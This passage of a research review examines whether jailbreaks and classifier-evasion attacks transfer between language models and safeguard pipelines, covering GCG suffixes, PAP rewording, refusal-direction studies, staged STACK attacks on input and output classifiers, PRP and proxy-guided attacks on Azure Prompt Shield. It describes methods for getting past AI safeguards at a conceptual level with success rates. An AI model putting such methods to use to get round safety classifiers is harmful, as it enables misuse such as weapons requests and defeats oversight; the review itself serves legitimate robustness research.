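Attacks can also reuse a strategy rather than a specific text. Zou and colleagues sent each target the same suffix, but in some language-based attacks a second model writes a new jailbreak for every request and revises it when the target refuses. High success on many models then shows that the strategy is general, but an attacker who follows it needs feedback from each target. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their transfer test by developing the jailbreaks on the source model before trying them on the target. PAP and ReNeLLM, which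 both use language models to reword requests, still came second and third.

Small changes in wording can matter even when an attack includes an optimised string. A member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request for which the suffixes had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of the missing answers. These answers depended on both the string and the wording, and only the string came from the source model.

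### From one version to the next

The clearest case of transfer comes from two versions of the same developer's model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but answered all of them when the researchers used an unchanged jailbreak published on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The attack took about 15 minutes of work.

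Plain requests never succeeded, so the jailbreak accounts for the entire 100% success rate. Two further attacks, which the team did not present as copies of earlier ones, each succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the model was easy to jailbreak in general. The old jailbreak's success is therefore only partial evidence of a weakness specific to DeepSeek's models.

The jailbreak is designed to convince the model that its usual restrictions do not apply, much like the persona templates that failed on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An old public attack that fails on one company's models can therefore be completely effective against another's. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards had not fixed a publicly known flaw. They add that developers cannot patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so attackers can still exploit the flaw,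 including those who want a weak model for a proxy.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Results differ even when studies test the same model. Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of 36.3% for transferred attacks on GPT-4o, more than twice the highest rate Luo and Han measured for gradient-based attacks, although Luo and Han allowed many more tries. The two studies used different attacks and also differed in almost every other way.

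| Study | When a request counts as a success | Who judges the answer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | One suffix works, or any of four in the highest figures | The researchers, who accept any reasonable attempt to comply | Plain requests |
| Luo and Han | Any of 15 tries works (5 to 80 for other types of attack) | HarmBench's automated judge | Plain requests with equal tries |
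| Wu and colleagues | A single attack works, averaged over three runs | A model that scores only the answer | Unoptimised jailbreaks, on open models only |
| Xu and colleagues | A jailbreak developed on the source works on the target | An automated judge | None for transfer |

The judge matters because a harmful-looking answer may not help with the original request. The main judge in Wu and colleagues' study scores the answer without seeing the request, and counts it as a success if it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that the answer is unsafe. An attack can therefore succeed by changing the subject to something else harmful, which would not count under McKenzie and colleagues' stricter scoring.

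The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly calls 1% of refusals harmful, and its errors are independent. A model that refuses every time would appear to fail on about 14% of requests after 15 tries (1 − 0.99^15), and on about 55% after 80. Luo and Han's plain requests pass through the same judge the same number of times, so the gap between the attack's success rate and theirs is more trustworthy than the attack's success rate alone.

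Reporting only the best of several attacks raises the figures further. A researcher who tries five transferred attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 can report the 44% success rate of the best one, Adaptive, but an attacker who picks one of the five at random can expect 11%. Testing on Vicuna first would not have shown the attacker which to choose, because Adaptive and GCG both scored 100% there.

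## Why do some attacks transfer while others fail?

GCG and Adaptive did equally well on Vicuna but very differently on Claude Sonnet 4, so something other than success on the source model must determine whether an attack transfers. Most proposed explanations come from research on image classifiers, where the same question came up years before ChatGPT.

### What image classifiers have in common

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as a photo with altered pixels that looks the same to a person. The same image often fools a second classifier, even one with a different design.

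Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived one reason mathematically. An attacker with white-box access to a proxy follows its gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and for small changes the effect on the target is roughly:

```
fall in target's score = length of step
                         × size of target's gradient
                         × cosine of the angle between the two gradients
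```

The cosine measures how closely the two gradients align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions.

Suppose two numbers describe a request, and each classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, so the gradient of the score is the pair of weights. Every classifier's score starts 0.5 above its threshold. The attacker takes a step of length 0.6 against the proxy's gradient, which changes the two numbers by −0.48 and −0.36.

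| Classifier | Weights | Cosine with proxy | Change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | −0.60 | Passes |
| Target A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | −0.58 | Passes |
| Target B | (0, 1) | 0.6 | −0.36 | Blocked |
| Target C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | Blocked |

A step of 0.84 would also get past target B, but no step in this direction gets past target C. For a jailbreak, a longer step would mean a heavier disguise, which tends to make the model's answer worse.

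Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits and on detectors of Android malware. They trained the proxies on different data from the targets and never queried the targets. Proxies that were better aligned with their targets produced more effective attacks. The malware test is the closer parallel to a jailbreak, because the attacker had to keep the program working, just as a jailbreak has to keep the harmful question. The size of the target's gradient, which does not depend on the proxy, also mattered. Some targets are easier to fool than others, which is consistent with Meade and colleagues' finding that suffix transfer depended heavily on how the developer had trained the target.

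Gradients describe only how a model responds to very small changes in its input. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the regions in which two classifiers make mistakes overlap. For one pair of networks trained on digits, there were on average 44 independent directions in which a change fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. For another pair with a different design, the figures were 15 and 2.

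They also measured each classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes. An image had to move an average of 1.64 units in the direction of the attack to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had been hardened by training on adversarial examples. The attacks moved images by up to 5 units, enough to cross both boundaries.

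*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that separately trained classifiers make the same mistakes because they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. In images, these patterns predict the right label well, but people do not notice them, and a tiny change can reverse them. Training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from relying on them.

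In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier only on images that looked mislabelled. For instance, they might alter a picture of a dog until an existing classifier took it for a cat, then label it "cat". The new classifier still got 63.3% of ordinary test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about cats. They then trained five network designs on images of this kind. The designs that learned more from the images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

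This does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built some that did not transfer and from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful.

Two classifiers can also be equally easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two pixels in every image to add a mark that only the quadratic classifier could use. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the changes that fooled each one, as a staged attack does to get through the layers of a pipeline.

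### Attacks on the input and attacks on internal representations

After this history, it was surprising that most image jailbreaks failed to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to where the attack enters the model. All language models can take text as input, but each converts it into its own representations, which are lists of numbers. The paper proposes that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on representations transfer only if the two models' representations happen to line up.

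They prove this for a simple case. Take two networks that give the same output for every input, but whose representations are rotated relative to each other. Write r(x) for the first network's representation of input x, w for the weights that turn it into an output, and Q for the rotation:

```
change the input from x to x + c:        both outputs change by w · (r(x + c) − r(x))
add d to the representation, network 1:  output changes by w · d
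add d to the representation, network 2:  output changes by w · (Qd)
```

An attack on the input has exactly the same effect on both networks, but an attack on the representation has the same effect only if the rotation leaves the relevant direction unchanged. If the rotation is random, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. With H numbers in the representation, the average size of the push is about √(2/πH) of the original effect, or 1.2% for H = 4,096.

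The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so any input attack that works on one must also work on the other. It gives a reason why representation attacks fail to transfer, but it can't be used to predict which text jailbreaks will succeed on models that behave differently.

The experiments follow the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks that changed the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on the one they were built on, while attacks that changed the internal layers did much worse. Among the internal layers, changes to the first transferred best, possibly because the networks had diverged least there.

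Soft prompts are sequences of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of text. Those optimised on one of eight models mostly failed to make the others more harmful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the soft prompts' success on the source models also varied a lot from run to run.

They then returned to a set of vision-language models that image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between, and optimised a text suffix on two models at a time. The success rate of a single suffix on the other 14 models ranged from 0% to 100%. Suffixes seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model, while a shared vision component made little difference. Text jailbreaks can therefore transfer between models where image jailbreaks did not, but they don't always do so.

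Gupta and colleagues classify image jailbreaks as representation attacks because each vision-language model's adapter converts images into numbers in its own way. When they skipped the adapter and optimised those numbers directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

Newer methods suggest that this is not a fixed rule about images. UltraBreak's images transferred better than earlier ones. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports image jailbreaks that beat an earlier method by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its general approach also uses data on how the targets respond.

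An outsider cannot feed soft prompts into a commercial model, so every attack on a deployed pipeline must be an ordinary input. Wu and colleagues searched within the source model's representations but converted the result back into text, and the attack transferred to all 45 targets to some degree. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, the final input probably matters more for transfer than where the attacker searched for it.

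### What a transferable suffix does inside the model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for measurable properties that separate suffixes that transfer from those that don't (*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, 2025). For each of four open models, they used GCG to produce 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

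Their measurements rely on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues (2024) discovered. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. Adding it to the model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues measured how strongly each request points in the refusal direction without a suffix, how far the suffix pushes it back along that direction, and how far the suffix shifts it sideways from that direction. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each property on the log-odds of success, with all three in the same statistical model.

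| Property | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | From Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request points towards refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix pushes away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Suffix shifts sideways | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The push is the most consistent predictor. With the other properties at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests predicted very little.

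Only the last column covers transfer between models, from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5. The other four cover transfer to new requests on the same model. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 that no property had a significant effect. Suffixes transferred better from the more resistant model to the less resistant one than the other way round, which may help explain why a weak proxy is a poor guide to a strong target.

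The correlation with the push is also limited as evidence, because a suffix can succeed only if the model stops refusing, and a weaker refusal signal is close to a description of that success. Ball and colleagues therefore tried changing the properties deliberately. When they altered GCG to favour a larger push on Llama 3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 in 40,000 combinations (1.4% to 2.1%). Favouring a larger sideways shift raised successes from 29 to 53 in 2,000. Both results come from the best of six settings, and the strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG.

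They also reworded requests to point more or less towards refusal. Requests that pointed more towards refusal were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The interventions support a small causal role for these properties, but were run only within single models. An attacker without access to the target's activations could not measure the push on them.

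### How similar the models are

If attacks exploit what two models share, they should transfer better between models that are more alike. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests.

They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and then calculated how far two models' lists of neighbours overlap:

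```
similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model
```

The measure ignores rotation, so two models can score highly even if a representation attack would fail between them.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, very similar models never showed a weak relationship, while dissimilar models showed anything from weak to strong. Similarity therefore seems to be sufficient for jailbreaks to transfer, but not necessary. The test measures which jailbreaks work on the target, not how many, so the relationship can be strong even if few jailbreaks succeed on a resistant target.

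To test whether similarity causes transfer, researchers made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless questions, a process called distillation. They did this for three pairs of models from different families, and in one pair similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then transferred more successfully to the model it imitated, even though the training data contained none of that model's responses to harmful requests. This held for existing jailbreaks and for new ones optimised on the trained model.

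This experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but the extra training could have changed more than similarity. Training the same model on answers from an unrelated model would show how much of the gain depends on imitating the target. Angell and colleagues note that transfer did not rise exactly in step with similarity, perhaps because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Meade and colleagues' failed transfers between two sizes of Llama 2 suggest that belonging to the same family is a poor substitute for measured similarity when predicting transfer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports differences even between models trained the same way. Its researchers had to rotate one model's refusal direction to fit a model from another training run before testing whether it worked there, much as in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

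Starting from the same trained model matters more. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions, and soft prompts transferred consistently between them. The versions' representations had an average pairwise cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Fine-tuned versions start from the same weights and largely keep the same internal coordinates, whereas models that share only training data and a developer need not.

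Similar behaviour can also be a better guide to a model's vulnerability than a shared developer. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers to the same questions. Models that gave similar answers tended to be similarly easy to jailbreak, and harmless questions revealed this about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Choosing a defence developed on the most similar model worked 4.1% better than choosing one from the same provider. But they measured overall vulnerability, and two models with the same overall vulnerability can be susceptible to entirely different jailbreaks.

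### Overfitting to the proxy

An attack can also fail to transfer because the attacker has optimised it too closely for the proxy. Suppose one candidate text lowers the proxy's score by 0.5, with 0.4 coming from a weakness that the target shares and 0.1 from a quirk of the proxy. A second text lowers it by 0.7, with 0.2 coming from the shared weakness and 0.5 from quirks. A search on the proxy would select the second text, even though the first lowers the target's score by twice as much.

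*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) attributes transfer failures to attacks that aim for one predefined harmful answer. These attacks come to depend on how the source model responds to particular tokens in a particular order, and another model responds differently. This could be why longer searches sometimes made Zou and colleagues' suffixes transfer worse.

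Demontis and colleagues found that simpler proxies usually produced attacks that transferred better. A complex classifier's score can rise and fall sharply with small changes to the input, and the peaks and dips move when the classifier is trained on different data. An attack that exploits one of these dips may therefore fail even on a second classifier of the same design. Simpler proxies have smoother scores with fewer accidental dips, and their attacks still transferred better when the proxies were trained on only a fifth of the data. These were small classifiers, though, and a language model that is too simple may be unable to interpret a complicated jailbreak.

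Stopping the search as soon as an attack beats the proxy can also hurt transfer, because an attack that only just succeeds has no margin for differences in the target. Demontis et al. and Angell et al. both report that stronger attacks transfer better. More optimisation therefore helps as long as it exploits weaknesses the proxy and target share, but hurts once it mostly exploits the proxy's quirks. The attacker cannot tell from the proxy's score alone when that change happens.

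Overfitting only partly explains Wu and colleagues' results. The search that did worse on the source did better on the targets, as we would expect from overfitting. But it also favoured attacks that were sensitive to small changes, which should have depended more on the source's quirks. Stability on the proxy is evidently not a reliable sign that an attack will transfer.

Optimising an attack against several proxies at once should reduce overfitting, because exploiting a quirk of one model rarely helps against the others. But it does not always do so, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with images they optimised on eight models.

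### From models that refuse to classifiers that score

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely on external classifiers, since training a model to refuse does not remove the flaws in its representations. Such classifiers help only if they do not have similar flaws.

The older explanations, gradient alignment and shared fragile patterns, come from research on classifiers and don't require a model that can refuse, so they should apply to safeguard models, at least in principle. But the formula for small steps is only a rough guide to jailbreaks, because text changes a whole token at a time and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can.

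The refusal-direction explanation is harder to extend to a safeguard model that only scores text, because such a model has nothing to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, and showed that jailbreaks can affect one without the other. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal may therefore leave the harm just as recognisable to a classifier. This could be why PAP did well against McKenzie and colleagues' bare model but not against their best pipeline. That is an inference, because their experiment did not examine the models' internal activity.

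*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) directly tested whether altered texts that had fooled small toxicity classifiers would also fool Llama Guard 2, a safeguard model from Meta. Between 1.8% and 3.1% of the attacks transferred on one dataset, and between 8% and 15% on another.

Llama Guard 2 recognised just 6.5% of the toxic comments in the first dataset. An attack counted only if the classifier had judged the original text correctly, so few attacks on toxic comments could count. The lower figures therefore do not show that it was robust. On the second dataset, which matched its categories better, 31% to 42% of attacks on toxic texts transferred. The study concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not the architecture, but it tested only one target, so its evidence for ruling out architecture is weak.

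Image attacks on safeguard models transferred far less. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) optimised images to make a safeguard model flag harmless inputs as unsafe. The images succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were optimised against, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on others. The paper attributes the difference to the models' different vision components, as Gupta and colleagues do. These results might not apply to jailbreaks, which need the safeguard to make the opposite mistake and pass harmful inputs as safe.

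Shared ancestry could also affect whether attacks transfer between safeguard models, because developers often build these models by fine-tuning open language models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists four published examples. Aegis 2.0 is a fine-tuned Llama 3, MD-Judge is a fine-tuned Mistral, ShieldGemma is based on Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 comes from Meta, the developer of Llama. By analogy with the 13 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Aegis 2.0 and Llama Guard 3 might share more weaknesses with each other than with the other two. But the experiments on soft prompts, suffixes and similarity measured whether language models gave harmful answers, and none tested a safeguard model. Researchers could test this directly by developing text attacks on Aegis 2.0 and comparing how well they work on Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

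## Do attacks built on a proxy pipeline work on a different pipeline?

In the most direct test so far, an attack built on one pipeline got harmful answers from another to 33% of a set of questions about weapons. McKenzie and colleagues searched for text that fools the first pipeline's classifiers, then used it against a pipeline with different classifiers. When they tuned the attack on the target itself, it worked on 71% of the questions. Both pipelines consisted of small open models, and the researchers used more access to the target than their summary of the result implies.

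### The questions and the judge

The questions come from ClearHarm, a set of 179 requests. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built it because older sets contain many requests that a model could reasonably answer. For example, StrongREJECT, a widely used set of 313 requests, includes a request for a bot that automates hate speech. If the attacker removes the word "hate", the request becomes acceptable, and the answer still gives them most of what they wanted. An attack that rewords requests can therefore look very effective on such a set.

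To avoid this, Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted requests that are useful only for causing harm. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to suggest categories, picked five (biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code), and had the model write examples of each.

They report that ClearHarm is harder for attackers than the older sets, but in the STACK experiments this was true only when a good classifier guarded the model, probably because an unambiguous request gives a classifier less reason for doubt. On the bare Qwen3-14B model, ClearHarm was easier. PAP, the attack that rewords requests persuasively, succeeded on 99% of ClearHarm and 65% of StrongREJECT.

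GPT-4o judged the answers. McKenzie and colleagues first removed the text meant to fool the output classifier from each answer, so that it could not also fool the judge. They found this judge stricter than a search for refusal phrases, which many earlier studies used.

### The target pipeline

McKenzie and colleagues compared six safeguard models, each of which checked both the requests to Qwen3-14B and its answers. Four of them (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma) are purpose-built. The other two are ordinary chat models, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, which the researchers turned into classifiers by asking whether a text was dangerous and showing them two worked examples. The score comes from the probabilities that the chat model assigns to the two possible replies:

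```
score = p("yes") / (p("yes") + p("no"))
```

To set the thresholds, they ran 4,000 harmless requests through each pipeline. They considered only pairs of thresholds at which the pipeline refused less than 15% of these requests, and chose the pair at which the two classifiers refused the most similar shares. Some of the requests came from a collection of harmless questions that language models often refuse by mistake, so the pipelines might refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic. For Gemma 2, the thresholds were 0.047 for requests and 0.011 for answers, so the pipeline could block a text even when the classifier gave "no" a far higher probability than "yes".

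They then tried three attacks that use no feedback from the target. Besides PAP, they used ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside an ordinary task, and Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the text. PAP had 40 tries per request, ReNeLLM had 200 and Best-of-N had 1,000.

| Attack success rate on ClearHarm (on StrongREJECT), % | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
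| No safeguard | 99 (65) | 100 (76) | 62 (25) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84 (57) | 28 (0) | 4 (0) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77 (47) | 42 (1) | 3 (0) |
| WildGuard | 64 (41) | 100 (4) | 4 (0) |
| ShieldGemma | 13 (24) | 1 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Qwen3 with examples | 1 (33) | 9 (20) | 0 (3) |
| Gemma 2 with examples | 0 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Gemma 2 with worked examples did best, even though Google trained ShieldGemma, a version of the same model, specifically for this job. WildGuard stopped almost all ReNeLLM attacks on StrongREJECT but none on ClearHarm, so a good result on one set of requests does not guarantee one on another.

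The staged attacks targeted the Gemma 2 pipeline. If all 179 requests failed, PAP's true success rate on such requests could still be as high as about 2%.

### The attack tuned on the target

PAP fails against this pipeline because it deals only with the main model. McKenzie and colleagues give the classifiers' scores for one question about chemical weapons:

| | Score of the request (blocked from 0.047) | Score of the answer (blocked from 0.011) |
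|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1.0000 | 0.0007 (a refusal) |
| Reworded by PAP | 0.9998 | 0.9964 |
| Staged attack | 0.0141 | 0.0019 |

The rewording got Qwen3-14B to answer but barely changed the request's score. The staged attack keeps the rewording and adds two pieces of text, one for each classifier.

The researchers found these texts with a search method called Confirm. It makes small random edits to a pool of candidate texts and keeps the edits that get more requests past the classifier. On the target, the only feedback was whether the classifier accepted or blocked each request.

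They started with the input classifier. They ran 20 searches, each from a different random starting point (seed), for text that gets reworded requests past it, and took three of the results to the next stage. The output classifier checks only what the main model writes, so the attack also includes an instruction for the main model to repeat a given text in its answer. They ran another 60 searches for a text that makes the whole answer pass.

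The best of their four complete attacks reached a 71% success rate on ClearHarm within 40 rewordings per question. They had searched for the added texts using StrongREJECT requests, so the texts also had to work on new questions. The pipeline still gave some protection, since PAP alone had reached 99% on the model without the pipeline. When they repeated the experiment with three other main models and on StrongREJECT, the success rate stayed above 30% in every case.

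### The attack built on the proxy

For the transfer experiment, McKenzie and colleagues built a proxy from Qwen3 classifiers and prompted them with a short question and no worked examples. They made this prompt much simpler than the target's to test whether an attack could transfer to a more complex filter. Confirm now used the classifiers' scores, but not their gradients.

The researchers ran ten searches for each classifier. The searches cost about $30, compared with about $1,000 for the attack tuned on the target. This was partly because the researchers could test the proxy's output classifier on an existing collection of harmful answers, so they didn't need a main model to write new ones.

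The search on the proxy therefore did not involve a main model. To get past the target's main model, the researchers again used PAP, which requires no practice. The experiment shows that text that gets past one classifier can get past another, but it does not test whether a jailbreak developed on a proxy's main model would work on the target's.

That made little difference here because PAP worked so well on Qwen3-14B, but it would matter a great deal on some commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues found PAP ineffective against Claude Opus 4, and in Luo and Han's tests it succeeded on only 3% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Either model would probably refuse requests made with the same attack, even if both classifiers let them through.

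The transferred attack succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm. PAP alone never succeeded, so the additions to the reworded question must account for the whole 33%. These additions include two optimised texts and an instruction to repeat one of them, and the instruction itself changes the text both classifiers receive. Rerunning the attack with random text in place of the optimised text would show how much of the 33% came from the search on the proxy.

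### Was access to the target needed?

Although the paper's abstract speaks of "no access to the target pipeline", its later phrase "minimal access" is closer to what the researchers did.

| Step | System used | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Search for texts that fool the classifiers | Proxy | Classifiers' scores |
| Choice of the best texts | Target's classifiers, one at a time | How well each text worked |
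| Rewording of the questions | Neither | None |
| Final attack | Whole target pipeline | Up to 40 replies per question |

The search needed no access to the target, but choosing among its results did, and that choice can matter as much as the search. Suppose the ten texts for each classifier vary evenly in quality, so that the worst never gets a request past the target's corresponding classifier and the best does so 60% of the time. If the two classifiers' decisions are independent, a random pair of texts, one for each classifier, gets past both 9% of the time on average, and the best pair does so 36% of the time.

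McKenzie and colleagues expect that an attacker could also choose by testing complete attacks, but they did not measure how many requests this would take or what success rate the attacker would achieve.

Trying forty rewordings per question also generates a lot of traffic. At a 33% success rate, about 120 of the 179 questions never produce a harmful answer, so an attacker who tried the whole set would send about 4,800 requests on those questions alone.

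Each try has a low chance of success, about 1% if the chance were the same for every try and question, but repeated tries make success more likely. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), only 10.6% of rewordings got past a single safeguard, WildGuard, but 67% of the harmful requests had at least one rewording that did.

### What did not transfer

In preliminary experiments, McKenzie and colleagues found that longer texts transferred worse, so they kept the texts in the transfer attack much shorter than those in the attack tuned on the target. They don't explain why longer texts transferred worse, but overfitting is a natural explanation, since a longer text gives the search more ways to exploit quirks of the proxy.

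The transfer attack also required the text for the output classifier to come at the end of the main model's answer. This works if the classifier checks only the complete answer. A classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it reaches the harmful content first and can stop the answer before that text appears.

To fool such a classifier, the text has to come at the beginning. The researchers tried and failed to transfer text of this kind from Qwen3 to the Gemma 2 classifier, so they expect their transfer attack not to work against such classifiers. The attack tuned on the target did place its text at the beginning, so text that fools the Gemma 2 classifier from that position does exist.

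This makes the 33% weaker evidence about commercial systems that check answers early, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. But checking answers this way can let the start of a harmful answer reach the user before the classifier reacts. McKenzie and colleagues point out that an attacker might piece together much of an answer from several such fragments.

### How certain is the 33%?

If McKenzie and colleagues used all 179 ClearHarm requests, a 33% success rate means 59 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 40%. The interval for the attack tuned on the target is about 64% to 77%, so the gap between the two attacks is much too large to be due to the choice of requests.

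The calculation treats the 179 requests as independent samples, but one language model wrote all of them in a single conversation, and requests in the same category may well succeed or fail together. The true interval is therefore probably wider.

More importantly, the interval covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions. The experiment had one proxy and one target, so the interval does not show how much the result would change with others. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 come from different developers, but both are chat models of similar size (8 and 9 billion parameters) answering a yes-or-no question. A company's classifier, trained on its own data, could differ from an attacker's proxy far more than these two models differ from each other.

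Choosing the best texts could also have raised the figure. If the researchers chose them using the same questions they used for the final result, some of the chosen texts' advantage would be luck and would not carry over to new questions.

Other conditions made the attack harder. The target was the strongest of the six defended pipelines, and its thresholds were too strict for a commercial service. PAP succeeded on most of ClearHarm against three of the other five, so an attacker would hardly need a proxy for them.

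In their plain-language summary, McKenzie and colleagues add that their models were probably much smaller than those in commercial pipelines, and that they did not generate training data on the scale that Anthropic did for its classifiers. They also tested only questions in English, nearly all about weapons.

The same researchers developed a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4 by attacking the components of its pipeline separately. It succeeded on 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and on all of them when they also allowed rewording. This shows that staged attacks can defeat a commercial pipeline. It doesn't show whether attacks built on a proxy pipeline work on a different one, because the researchers developed this jailbreak on Claude itself.

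The same work suggests that a proxy might help when the target gives an attack too little feedback to improve. On its own, Confirm made no progress against Claude's input classifier, because the classifier blocked every candidate. It succeeded only after the researchers had found a partly working jailbreak by hand. Davies and colleagues expect any search of this type to have the same problem on the strongest systems, where it would become near-random guessing. Scores from a proxy could in principle provide the missing feedback, if the proxy and the target shared enough weaknesses.

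### PRP, an earlier attack on output classifiers

Before STACK, *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) also made the main model repeat a text to get past the output classifier. It attacked models guarded only by an output classifier. The attack looks for a text that makes the classifier accept any answer beginning with it, then gets the main model to begin its answers with that text.

In their hardest setting, the attacker has no access to the classifier. They searched for the text on four small models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then used it against three larger ones that served as classifiers. They tried this with PAP on main models trained to refuse, and with plain requests on main models with little or no such training. The table gives the range over three main models in each case.

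| Attack success rate (%) | PAP alone | PAP with transferred text | Plain requests alone | Plain requests with transferred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B as classifier | 50–64 | 76–80 | 8–17 | 53–66 |
| GPT-3.5 as classifier | 0–12 | 80–88 | 8–19 | 80–85 |
| Gemini Pro as classifier | 46–56 | 74–80 | 4–13 | 59–67 |

GPT-3.5 fell from the best of the three classifiers to the worst after the attack. Mangaokar and colleagues conclude that keeping a classifier secret may not protect it.

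These rates are far higher than 33%, but PRP had an easier task. It faced no input classifier, which McKenzie and colleagues think would easily block its requests. PRP's targets were also general chat models that classified answers using a simple question from an earlier paper. If the four small models used the same question, which seems likely, the attacker effectively knew the target's prompt. In the STACK experiment, the proxy and the target differed in both model and prompt.

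PRP also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even if it was vague or useless. Not all of the increase came from fooling the classifier. PAP succeeded on 66% of requests to Llama 2 70B on its own, but on 74% to 80% when the model had a classifier and the attack included the transferred text. Mangaokar and colleagues attribute this to the attack's examples, which are meant to make the main model repeat the text but also make it more willing to answer.

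Two of their other findings agree with the STACK experiment. When they had access to the classifier, random edits worked about as well as edits chosen with gradients, so it is not surprising that McKenzie and colleagues managed without gradients. They also found that longer texts get past the classifier more often, but that the main model is less likely to repeat them correctly. This gives an attacker a reason to keep the text short even when the attack doesn't need to transfer.

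### Open classifiers as guides to a closed one

An attacker can also use a proxy to guide a search run on the target itself. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Azure Prompt Shield, a commercial input classifier from Microsoft that returns only a verdict. It is meant to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which trick a model into following instructions it should ignore.

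Hackett and colleagues used eight methods that change a few words of a text until the classifier accepts it. Each method first ranks the words by how much they influence the classifier, which is difficult without its scores. The researchers therefore took the ranking from an open classifier, Protect AI v2, and tried the changes on Azure as before. The middle and right columns of the table are averages over the eight methods.

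| Share of texts that Azure accepted (%) | Unchanged | Ranking from Azure's verdicts | Ranking from the open classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 jailbreaks | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 476 prompt injections | 41 | 64 | 70 |

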